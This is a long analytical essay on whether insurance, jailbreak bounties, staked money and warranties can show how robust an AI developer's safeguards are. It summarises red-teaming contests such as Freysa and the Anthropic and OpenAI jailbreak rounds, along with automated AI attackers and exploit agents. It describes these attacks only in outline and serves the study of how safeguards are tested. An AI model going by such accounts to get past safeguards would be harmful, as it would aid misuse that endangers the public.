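Developers sometimes take on a customer's risk themselves. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims arising from its Copilot AI tools. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. They describe the promise as both a "competitive requirement" and a credible signal of quality. Smaller companies have bought insurance to match these promises. All three writers have an interest in such insurance, since Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout was a consultant to it.

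A promise no longer signals quality once every competitor has to make it. Microsoft's announcement may have been informative while rivals were still deciding whether they could afford to match it. After they all did, customers could no longer use the promise to tell whose model was least likely to infringe copyright. Companies that don't match it may just be too small to pay for a lawsuit. If these companies buy insurance instead, their premiums could again distinguish careful companies from careless ones, provided that customers can see the premiums.

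The promise still helps customers. Like Grossman's full refunds, it moves the loss to the seller, so they have less need to know which model is safest. It also gives every seller a reason to prevent infringement.

No equivalent promise covers safeguards against jailbreaks. CSIS notes that the copyright promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google do not extend to bodily injury, fraud or cyberattacks carried out with AI. For those harms, OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

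### Whether insurers know enough to set a price

Insurers normally estimate future claims from past ones, but AI's loss record is short and erratic. CSIS lists AI-related losses ranging from the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and says that without a typical loss to work from, the premium is a guess. More data is arriving. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. But developers replace models every few months, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to losses from newer models.

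Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without data, and that testers can attack a live AI system far more cheaply than anyone could stress-test a nuclear power plant. Even so, by the 1970s nuclear insurers were estimating roughly one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be about the right order of magnitude. A government report had put the figure at one in 20,000. The example shows that insurers can price a risk with few past losses, but reactors change much more slowly than AI models, and Trout accepts that the speed of change is a real difficulty. Trout works for AIUC but says that the research came before the job and that the company did not fund it.

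Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and the evidence from it is mixed. According to a CSIS summary of their work, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and did little to enforce them. Trout and colleagues answer that some insurers did much better than others. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the share of premiums paid out as claims diverged further, with the gap between the best and worst insurers widening from 53 to 74 percentage points. In Germany, insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy.

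These figures don't prove that insurance made anyone safer, because the better insurers may have picked safer customers. But if insurers can identify safer companies, their willingness to cover a company is evidence about its security, even if they do nothing to improve it.

Trout also argues that insurance can restrain AI companies even if insurers cannot price individual systems accurately, because premiums based on a company's size and the scale of its business still make risky growth more expensive. But two developers of the same size and scale would then pay the same premium whether their safeguards were robust or fragile, so outsiders could not use the premium to tell which developer had robust safeguards.

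### Failures that happen all at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model and fail together, it still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It must therefore hold far more capital or refuse to cover them.

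Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80% of the models that businesses buy access to. A universal jailbreak for one of those models could lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once. Customers of a popular model might therefore pay higher premiums than customers of an obscure one with equally good safeguards.

The report recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model until they can manage this risk. That may keep insurers solvent, but it makes their prices less informative about the developer's safeguards. An insurer that doesn't cover model failures has no reason to study those safeguards closely, so its premiums will mostly reflect how each customer set up and supervised its own system.

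Developers could insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. CSIS reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have explored the idea. No outsider judges the risk when a captive sets its premium, unless the captive passes part of that risk to another insurer. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together, with each paying according to its risk. Its members would understand the technology and would lose money if they undercharged a careless rival. They would also have a reason to overcharge a competitor, although Trout notes that no single member would control the board.

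### Inspectors chosen by the companies they inspect

Under the risk-bond proposal, the developer would pay the auditor whose rating investors rely on. Companies that issue ordinary bonds also pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Under the proposal, a neutral body would assign auditors in rotation, auditors would sell no other services to the same developer, and an oversight board would review some of their reports at random. These rules would make it harder for a developer to shop for a friendly auditor, but an auditor would still lose nothing directly if it gave a good rating to a bond whose trigger was later met.

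Insurers do lose money in that situation, but the firm that inspects the system may not be the firm that pays. Armilla, for example, is a managing general agent, a business that selects customers and sets terms on behalf of insurers, who pay the claims. The insurers can stop working with an agent whose customers claim too often, but until then the agent can earn commission on policies that lose them money.

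AIUC combines even more of these roles. It writes AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents, and sells insurance alongside it. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand", since insurers can make companies take certain precautions before they are certified. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares AIUC-1 with three rival standards and discloses that AIUC employs three of its authors, including the lead author. AIUC has a reason to make the standard strict if it shares in the losses, and a reason to make it easy to pass if it earns more from certificates and commissions. An outsider judging the certificate would need to know how much of each claim AIUC itself would pay.

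## Do attackers try hard enough for the money?

Schneier doubted that capable attackers would compete for most prizes, which pay for only a few weeks of an expert's time. AI developers have offered enough prizes since 2024 to test this. People have put in thousands of hours for sums no professional would accept as wages, so a prize can attract far more work than it pays for. But much of that work was probably shallow, and developers have published no results for several prize rounds.

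### A prize that the players paid for

In November 2024, the makers of Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, challenged the public to talk it into handing over the money despite its instructions never to do so. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with each subsequent message. Seventy percent of the fees went into the pot. Within about a week, 195 players had sent 482 messages, and the last one won about $47,000.

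The pot grew because people paid to play, so its size did not show how confident the makers were in their agent. It would have grown just as fast if they had privately expected the agent to fail. If every message cost the advertised fee, the players spent about $53,000 in total, more than the winner received.

The fees also limited how hard anyone could try. *0xfreysa/agent* (Willison, 2024) reports that the price of a message had reached $444.36 by the end. At that price, a player needed at least a 1 in 106 chance of winning to break even, and nobody could afford to test a thousand variations. The average player sent two or three messages. But the agent's instructions and code were open to inspection, so players could plan an attack before paying to send it.

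None of the first 481 messages to Freysa won. That result was consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6% per message, and at that rate there would have been a 95% chance that at least one of the next 500 messages won.

### What developers' prizes have attracted

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their own money, mostly for universal jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic extended an invitation-only bounty to unreleased filters, and it tested later versions in a May 2025 round. OpenAI's first bounty covered ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can act on a user's behalf. OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, and offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team to get the answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept those terms. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions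 to five and covered the model only in one desktop coding app.

| Opened | Target | Top reward | Reported effort | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's prototype filters | $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's revised filters, in a public challenge | $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people answered every question; $55,000 paid |
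| May 2025 | Anthropic's filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | None given | Unclear |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | None given | None given |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | $25,000 | None given | None given |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $25,000 | None given | None given |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic's cyber safeguards, public round | Not stated | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
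| By June 2026 | Anthropic's cyber safeguards, private round | Not stated | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 | None given | None given |

The outcome of the May 2025 round is unclear because Anthropic later wrote that a bounty on its first generation of filters had produced one universal jailbreak, but did not say in which round. Anthropic has since offered up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that get the model to answer a set of biological questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 survey of these schemes. When OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier rounds. Outsiders can't tell whether it raised the reward because nobody won, because too few people entered, or because it thought a jailbreak of the newer model would do more damage.

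The public challenge of February 2025 is the best documented case. For a week, anyone could try to get a Claude model protected by filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. There was no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, but it paid all four.

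The prize may have helped, but the winners also had more time to learn how the filters behaved, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Participants could also see immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find that out by following the instructions.

Anthropic's first bounty took nearly as many hours as the later one but produced no universal jailbreak, so the number of hours was a poor guide to how severe the test was. The rounds also differed in other ways. In the first, the prototype filters also blocked many harmless requests, and a universal jailbreak had to produce ten answers instead of eight.

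The pay was low in both rounds. A $15,000 reward for 3,000 hours comes to $5 an hour even if someone wins it, and the $55,000 that Anthropic paid in February comes to about $15 an hour. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, $55,000 would have bought 440 hours, and participants worked more than eight times that. Most of them must have had other reasons to take part, such as curiosity or reputation.

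That weakens Schneier's complaint about small prizes, but not his complaint that nobody controls the analysis. In the 2026 public round, which Anthropic ran with Gray Swan, participants made 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours, an average of about 36 seconds each. Many were probably small variations on an attempt that had just failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists further limits. Participants could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not go back a step after the filters blocked them. They also attacked an older model with similar safeguards, not Fable 5.

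Professionals with better access made faster progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's own safeguards and within a few hours had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. The firm Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an earlier method so that it could exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but found no universal jailbreak. The public round required participants to complete whole tasks, so its two successes are not directly comparable to the institute's early result. Still, an outsider who knew only about the 100,000 failed attempts would have overestimated how long the safeguards could resist an expert.

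### How much the size of the prize matters

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, model how people decide whether to look for a flaw. Each person knows what the search would cost them in time and effort, and searches only if they expect to win more than that. If several people find the flaw, one of them gets the prize at random, so every new searcher lowers the others' expected winnings. When the crowd is very large, only the people with the lowest costs search, and they keep joining until the next one would lose money. With one possible flaw, the expected number of searchers, N, satisfies

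N = P × h × (1 − e^(−fN)) / c

Here P is the prize, h is the chance that the system has a flaw, f is the chance that any one searcher would find it, and c is the lowest cost of searching.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flaw, each searcher has a 10% chance of finding it if it exists, and a search costs $1,000.

| Prize | Expected searchers | Chance that someone finds the flaw, if it exists | Chance that there is no flaw, if nobody claims the prize |
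|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 or less | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| $25,000 | 5 | 37% | 61% |
| $50,000 | 22 | 89% | 90% |
| $100,000 | 50 | 99% | 99% |

A lone searcher has a 5% chance of winning, so a $20,000 prize is worth $1,000 to them, which just covers the cost of a search. A smaller prize would attract nobody, so its going unclaimed would be no evidence that the safeguards are robust. Doubling the prize from $25,000 to $50,000, as OpenAI did, would turn weak evidence into strong evidence in this example. But if a search cost $5,000, neither prize would attract anyone. An outsider therefore needs to know roughly what a serious attempt costs, as well as the size of the prize.

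Some people search for flaws for fun, which the model can represent as a negative search cost. That motive would explain why people attacked Anthropic's filters for two days without a prize. These people may also be the amateurs Schneier worried about. The model does not capture that problem well because, in its basic form, every searcher is equally likely to find a given flaw.

In the model, a reputation for strength also drives searchers away. If people come to believe that the chance of a flaw is 10% instead of 50%, the smallest prize that attracts anyone rises from $20,000 to $100,000. Something similar happened in Anthropic's private cyber round. After 2,000 submissions without a success, Anthropic began paying participants by the hour, citing the difficulty of the task and its wish to keep them engaged. Hourly pay makes sure that somebody keeps trying, but the wages are not a stake,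 because Anthropic pays the same amount whether the safeguards hold or fail.

Other bounties compete for the same people. Pogorelec reported that OpenAI offers $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary software. That is more than three times its reward for a universal biological jailbreak. The skills differ, but a researcher with both would have a financial reason to look for software flaws first.

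Low payouts can discourage people too. By mid-2026, OpenAI's public safety bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, had rewarded six findings, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes robust systems as the most likely explanation, but also suggests that few people may have known about the program or that OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay.

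### What else a jailbreak is worth

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, sell it or use it instead of claiming a bounty. Each option keeps a successful attack out of the record that outsiders see.

Publicity is the easiest reward to obtain. Many people post jailbreaks on social media for entertainment, and the private bounties require silence in return for payment. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. According to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Attackers can also get publicity for claims that a bounty's judges would reject, so a public claim is weaker evidence of fragile safeguards than a claim that earned a bounty.

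Others attack models as part of their jobs. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls on June 12, three days after the model's release, which led Anthropic to suspend it until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do everything in the report. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says the restriction "was bypassed within days". On either account, the release attracted capable attackers whom the bounty had not reached. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but its announcement doesn't mention a reward.

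A private buyer can offer less than a bounty and still be the better choice for a researcher who isn't sure the bounty will pay. An even chance of a $50,000 reward is worth $25,000 on average, less than a certain $30,000 from a buyer. The researcher may also be able to sell the jailbreak to a second buyer, whereas reporting it allows the developer to block it.

The value of misuse is clearest with smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically, because anyone who finds the right flaw can take the money. In November 2025 a thief took more than $120 million from one such service, Balancer, far more than any bounty described here. A jailbreak is usually harder to turn into cash. But someone who wants help building a weapon is not comparing that help with a $50,000 reward, so no realistic bounty would persuade them to report the jailbreak.

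A bigger stake would persuade some of the researchers who now publish or sell jailbreaks to claim the money instead. It would do less to attract people who want to use a jailbreak, and they are the attackers safeguards most need to stop.

### Attackers that cost about a dollar a try

AI systems can now do some of the searching, so a small prize pays for more of it. In 2025 they were much better at exploiting known flaws than at finding new ones. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 25 real software systems in which people had earned 40 bounties worth $10 to $30,485. With up to three attempts at each task, the best agent found a flaw on its own in 12.5% of cases, worth a total of $3,720 in bounties. When the researchers described the flaw, the best agent exploited it in 67.5% of cases.

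Even a low success rate can be profitable if attempts are cheap. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,849 recently released smart contracts with no known flaws, in a simulation so that nobody lost money. Each run cost $1.22 on average. The agent found two new flaws worth a total of $3,694, slightly more than the $3,476 it spent on fees. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000.

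That profit was small, but the amount that the best AI agents could steal was growing quickly. It doubled about every 1.3 months over the preceding year on contracts that real thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended. A few very large thefts make up most of the total, so it is a rough measure of the agents' skill.

AI attackers improved further in 2026. Anthropic asked its models to build working attacks from crashes in an older version of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, in 88.4%. Anthropic reports that a successor, Mythos 5.1, does better. Small teams can use such tools against well-defended companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers at a small Indian firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help in 2026. The attack was on the company's systems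 rather than a jailbreak of its models.

Not everyone who might enter a contest has access to the best automated attackers. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners. It aims to block high-risk security work on Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, and says it expects to block bug bounty work. A system that survives a public contest may therefore not have faced the strongest AI attackers. Developers can test their safeguards with their own unrestricted models, but outsiders then depend on the developers to report the results.

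Anthropic reported one such test. It built an automated attacker from a version of Claude that does not refuse harmful requests and set it to jailbreak other models. The attacker could make up to 400 moves per task, and it could go back or start again when the filters blocked it, which human participants in the bounty could not do. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. An outsider can learn more from these figures than from an unclaimed prize, because the same attacker made the same kind of effort against each model.

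An automated attacker is more dangerous if it learns from its failures. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) trained an AI opponent to play simple bargaining games against other models by keeping whatever changes to its approach raised its profit. In one game, two players divided 100 units, and each had costs of 30. Before training, the opponent made an average profit of about 20 against each of six models, so all six looked sound. After training, it made 65 against the weakest, which left that model with only 5 units. Its profit against GPT-5.2, the most resistant model, rose from 20 to 39, though that estimate is imprecise. The games did not involve jailbreaks, but the same method could work in a jailbreak contest with an automated grader, because it needs only a score after each attempt.

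Cheap automated attacks can make survival stronger evidence that safeguards are robust. At $1.22 a run, $10,000 pays for about 8,200 attempts, but only 80 hours of an expert's time at Schneier's rate. If the attempts are varied and competent, safeguards that survive them have passed a much harder test than most prizes used to pay for. In the earlier example, surviving serious effort raised an outsider's estimate that a system is robust from 50% to 66%, and surviving intense effort, which automation could make affordable, raised it to 90%.

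The result also goes out of date sooner. Xiao and colleagues estimated that efficiency improvements over about six months let attackers get 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same money. If attacks on safeguards became cheaper at that rate, a search that cost $10,000 in January would cost about $2,900 in July and under $900 the following January. A developer still advertising the first result would be describing safeguards that an attacker could test as thoroughly for less than a tenth of the original price. Jailbreaking costs may fall more slowly, since developers also use AI to find and close holes, but old results would still lose value.

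Anthropic's own claims about Fable 5 are limited in the same way. It said it expected its cyber filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and said it would update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the aim as making universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce, not impossible. A prize that goes unclaimed for a week could support such a claim, but neither the prize nor the claim implies that the safeguards would hold for a year.

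AI attackers also affect the decision to post a stake. They make intense attacks routine, so a smaller stake is enough to deter a developer with fragile safeguards from posting one. In the earlier example, the required stake falls from $4 million to about $2.2 million. This benefit lasts only as long as robust systems can withstand the attacks.

### Planting flaws to see who is looking

Outsiders usually cannot observe how hard people searched, but a developer can measure it by planting a known flaw. Gersbach and colleagues propose that a company do this in its software and offer a reward for finding the planted flaw, alongside the bounty for real ones.

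Planted flaws were mainly meant to attract more searchers. A planted flaw certainly exists, so people know there is a prize to win. In the earlier example, a $20,000 prize for a real flaw attracted nobody. If the company instead offers $10,000 for the real flaw and $10,000 for a planted one that every searcher will find, about 14 people search, and they have a 75% chance of finding the real flaw if it exists. One planted flaw is enough, and because it serves only to attract searchers, the company should spend that part of the budget on the flaw that is easiest to find. In the model, everyone who searches looks for both flaws, but in practice some people would find the easy one, collect the money and leave.

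Planted flaws can also show how many people are searching and how far they have got. In the earlier example, an unclaimed prize raised the outsider's estimate of the chance of robustness to only 58%, because the outsider could not tell serious effort from slight. Suppose the developer had also planted a flaw that searchers would find 80% of the time with serious effort and 10% of the time with slight effort. If someone finds the planted flaw while the main prize goes unclaimed, the estimate rises to 64%, close to the 66% that would apply if the outsider knew the effort was serious. If nobody finds it, the estimate falls to 54%.

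This works only if outsiders believe that the developer planted the flaw in advance. Otherwise a developer could pass off a real flaw as a planted one, or claim that searchers had missed a flaw that never existed. A notary could certify the planted flaw beforehand. The developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the details of the flaw until the developer reveals them and prevents anyone from changing them in the meantime. A zero-knowledge proof would show searchers at the start that the flaw exists without revealing where it is, but it is harder to build for practical software.

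None of these methods proves that the planted flaw was hard to find. A developer with fragile safeguards could plant an easy one, wait for someone to report it, and advertise the report as evidence of a thorough search. An independent party should therefore decide how hard the flaws are to find, and ideally use several that range from easy to very hard.

Developers may struggle to plant a weakness of a chosen difficulty in an AI system's safeguards, because a model learns its behaviour in training, whereas a programmer can insert a specific error into ordinary code. Leaving a real weakness in a public system would also be reckless. A developer could instead use a separate copy of the system, add a harmless topic to the forbidden list, and protect it less strongly than the dangerous topics. The developer would then need to test the weakness on testers of known skill to learn how hard it was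 to find.

Graded questions are a simpler substitute. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, 339 people got past the first question and four got past the eighth. If nobody had answered all eight, outsiders could still have judged how close the attackers came from the number who reached the sixth or seventh.

A developer would also have to repeat the measurement. Research that Gersbach and colleagues cite found that the chance of finding bugs in a bounty program falls in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the program's age. By that formula, the chance after a year is about a fifth of the chance after the first week. Planting a new flaw every few months would help revive interest and would show whether anyone was still searching.

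## Which defenders post stakes, and what they leave out

Developers decide whether to stake money on their safeguards, on which system, and on what terms. In the signalling models, this self-selection helps outsiders because only developers with robust systems choose to post a stake. But a developer can stake money only on its safest product, define narrowly which failures trigger a payout, or withdraw the stake before anyone can claim it. AI developers have posted too few stakes to show how common these choices are. Computer security vendors have a longer record, as some have promised since 2014 to pay customers whom their products fail to protect.

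### Do better security products carry warranties?

WhiteHat Security, which audited its customers' systems, made the first notable promise. In 2014 it offered to refund its fees and pay the first $250,000 of the costs if someone hacked a customer. Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, counted 14 vendors that had publicly announced a warranty, with limits from $50,000 to $5 million. Six of them sold endpoint protection, software that guards individual computers and servers.

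Woods used that part of the market to test whether better products carry warranties. Of 31 endpoint products with about 13,600 customer ratings in total, five came with a warranty. Those five averaged 4.81 stars out of five, against 4.46 for the rest. Woods and Simpson's theory predicts a gap in this direction, and the gap is too large to be chance if the ratings are independent.

However, only five companies offered a warranty, and anything else they had in common could explain the gap. Three of them sold products that were among the seven with the most ratings, so they may be large companies that can afford both a warranty and good customer service. Customers reward good service in their ratings, but they struggle to judge how well a product stops attacks, even after installing it, because a weak product seems as good as a strong one if nobody attacks them. Some of the people who rated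 these products may not have had a warranty. One of the five companies, CrowdStrike, attached its warranty to what its *Taking Protection to a New Level* (2018) called its "most comprehensive solution".

Woods concludes only that warranties seem to signal "some aspect of quality". Woods works for Coalition, an insurer whose policies compete with warranties, so this mildly favourable finding runs against the employer's interest.

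### What the warranties exclude

Woods and Moore had earlier read the terms of 15 warranties. Ten of them promised only to repair or replace a faulty product, so the vendor would pay nothing towards the cost of an attack. The other five did cover some of those costs, but none of the 15 covered regulators' fines or claims from third parties. The terms of three vendors show how much a headline limit can leave out:

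| Warranty | Headline limit | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsTech, code review (2017) | $5m | Losses from flaws already publicly known at the time of the review | Losses from flaws not yet publicly known |
| Rubrik, back-ups (2021) | $5m | Ransoms for the key to locked files | Ransoms to stop attackers leaking data |
| CrowdStrike, managed endpoint protection (2018) | $1m | A breach within the protected environment | Breaches elsewhere |
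| CrowdStrike, managed endpoint protection (2026) | $1m or $2m, at $2,000 per affected device | Ransomware expenses | Other kinds of breach |

Rubrik's exclusion is reasonable, since back-ups restore lost data but cannot keep it secret. AsTech's is easier to misread, because a customer might take a $5 million promise to mean that the reviewers would find the serious flaws in the customer's code. AsTech promised only to find flaws that were already public. An AI developer could similarly stake $5 million on its system resisting jailbreaks that researchers had already published. Developers of both robust and fragile systems could block those jailbreaks before posting the stake, so it would not show which systems were robust.

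Another vendor, which sold monitoring, paid only for breaches by advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time). Woods and Moore found this strange, because less skilled attacks are presumably easier to detect. A vendor that trusted its product should have been happier to cover those.

CrowdStrike's breach warranty now has a higher limit but covers less. CrowdStrike (2018) offered up to $1 million "if a breach occurs within the protected environment". The current terms, in CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty*, cover only ransomware. CrowdStrike pays at most $2,000 per affected device, so a customer with 50 affected devices can recover no more than $100,000, and reaching the $2 million limit takes 1,000 devices. Customers must also keep the recommended settings on their protected devices at all times and require a second login step on internet-facing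 services. These precautions are sensible, but a customer who lapses may lose cover just when an attacker exploits the lapse.

Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties* reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had not paid any claims in four years. Coalition, which sells the rival product, treats this as proof that such warranties are largely marketing, but it could equally mean that the product works. If 1,000 customers had a warranty that covered every serious attack, and an ordinary product let through one such attack per hundred customers each year, the vendor would expect 40 claims in four years. Having none would then be strong evidence of a better product. If the warranty covered only one in a hundred of those attacks, the vendor would expect 0.4 claims, and even an ordinary product would have a 67% chance of producing none. The company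 may also have rejected claims, so an outsider would need to know how many customers made them and why any were rejected.

Customers may never notice that a warranty pays out only in narrow circumstances. *A reexamination of the "lemons" market* cites evidence that consumers rarely read and compare warranties before they buy. Woods and Moore think the exclusions are useful to those who do read them, because a vendor that must list what it won't pay for finds it harder to exaggerate what its product can do. Similarly, if an AI developer staked money on its safeguards against biological jailbreaks but left out cyberattacks, a careful reader would have a reason to ask about its cyber safeguards.

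### Stakes as advertising

Four of the six cyber warranties that vendors launched before 2020 had apparently disappeared by 2024, according to the insurer Coalition. Woods told Coalition that vendors have little reason to continue a warranty once it has earned them a "quick splash in the press". Some warranties ended for other reasons. Another company bought WhiteHat, and Cymmetria closed after a private equity firm acquired it. Either way, customers lost their protection, and most had probably not needed it yet, since Coalition estimates that a large business makes a cyber insurance claim about once every 15 years.

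A short term makes a stake cheaper for a developer with a fragile system. In the running example, where being believed is worth $2 million, the fragile system has a 50% chance of losing the stake over the full term. If that term is a year and attackers try equally hard throughout, the chance in the first two months is only about 11%. A developer that could collect the whole $2 million in publicity in those two months and then withdraw the stake would put up as much as about $18 million on a fragile system, instead of $4 million. A minimum term, fixed in advance, would prevent this.

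### Warranties on cars and servers

Car buyers know more about the quality of what they are buying than buyers of security software do, so cars allow a stricter test. *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties* (Lázár, 2014) reviews two studies of the American car market that reach different conclusions.

Chu and Chintagunta compared the length of cars' engine and transmission warranties with the cars' quality scores from *Consumer Reports*. Cars with longer warranties had higher scores, but this correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for the manufacturer. They concluded that buyers who knew the manufacturer learned nothing more from the warranty. Better manufacturers may still offer longer warranties, which would help a buyer who had never heard of any of them. But people judging AI safeguards nearly always know who the developer is, so a stake has to add information beyond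 the developer's reputation. It is more likely to do so if the developer stakes money on one of its models and declines to do so on another.

Choi and Ishii studied car buyers' choices and found that warranty length mattered more when *Consumer Reports* had not rated the car, and much less when the buyer had already owned that brand. Buyers apparently relied on the warranty when they had less other information, as the signalling theory predicts. This shows that they believed the signal, but it doesn't show whether they were right to believe it.

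The same study compared two newer brands with established rivals. Hyundai's warranty was two years longer than Honda's, and Lexus's was two years longer than BMW's, but the extra cover did not make up for the rival's stronger reputation in either case. A long warranty can therefore reflect how badly a company needs buyers' trust as well as how good its cars are. Manufacturers of computer servers offered warranties of similar length. The economists who studied that market assumed from the start that buyers could learn little about quality from such warranties, an outcome known as pooling.

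### Defenders who earn money from failed attacks

Some AI games resemble a stake more closely than Freysa did, because the defender puts up its own money. The defender also earns money when attackers fail.

Nethermind's *Teeception* describes a game in which defenders back an AI agent with cryptocurrency. Attackers try to talk the agent out of the money, and the defender earns part of the fees from failed attempts. The software did not yet work in January 2025. HackQuest's *InjectMe* (2026) describes a similar game that was built for a programming competition and is already running. In its tournament mode, 80% of each fee goes into the prize pool, 10% to the defender and 10% to the platform. In its bounty mode, attacks are free and the defender earns nothing.

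Fees change which defenders will post a stake. Suppose that the developer in the running example expects to earn $1 million in fees, whether its system is robust or fragile. It will then post as long as it expects to lose no more than $3 million, instead of $2 million:

| | Most a fragile developer will stake | Most a robust developer will stake | Stakes that separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fees | $2m / 0.5 = $4m | $2m / 0.05 = $40m | $4m to $40m |
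| $1m in expected fees | $3m / 0.5 = $6m | $3m / 0.05 = $60m | $6m to $60m |

The fragile developer would post a $5 million stake with fees but not without them, so an outsider who overlooked the fees would wrongly conclude that the stake ruled out a fragile developer. Even if nobody treated the stake as evidence, the fragile developer would stake up to $2 million, because the fees alone would cover its expected loss.

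In practice the two kinds of developer may not earn the same fees. A fragile system stops earning when someone breaks it. If it earned only $500,000, its developer's limit would be $5 million. But more people may pay to attack a system they think they can beat.

InjectMe also keeps a public record of how many attacks each agent has survived, which a defender could inflate cheaply. If it paid $1,000 in fees to send weak attacks to its own agent, it would get $100 back directly, and another $800 would go into the prize pool, which HackQuest says the defender keeps if nobody wins. A record of $1,000 worth of failed attacks would then have a net cost of $100. An outsider should therefore give little weight to the number of attempts without knowing who made them.

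### A contest that screened the defences first

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a panel could decide which defences deserved a stake. Most of the organisers worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. A defence was a program that labelled a photograph "bird" or "bicycle", or declined to label it. Attackers would see all its code and could submit any image that human judges unanimously agreed was a bird or a bicycle. They would break the defence if it confidently mislabelled a single image.

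A defence first had to pass a screen. It needed perfect accuracy on at least 80% of a set of ordinary test images, so that it could not win by declining every question, and it had to withstand every attack that anyone had already submitted. The organisers would then publish it without a stake. It could acquire one in two ways:

- A review board would regularly choose the best defences and put up a small prize for breaking each one.
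- A team could pay for the prize itself, and would get its money back if nobody ever broke the defence.

The first defence to survive for 90 days with a stake would win half of the total prize pool.

When the board put up the money, the stake reflected the board's confidence rather than the team's, since the team would lose nothing if its defence failed. The board also required only a "non-zero chance" of winning. But if a similar panel of outsiders chose which of a developer's AI systems to stake, the developer could not offer only its safest one.

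The other route is a true stake, which is more informative than InjectMe's fees because it comes with a prize for surviving. Suppose the developer in the running example wins an extra $1 million if its system survives. A robust developer has a 95% chance of winning this, so the prize is worth $950,000 to it but only $500,000 to a fragile one. Stakes between $5 million and $59 million would then separate the two. The same $1 million in fees raised the bottom of the range to $6 million, because a fragile developer earned the fees as easily as a robust one.

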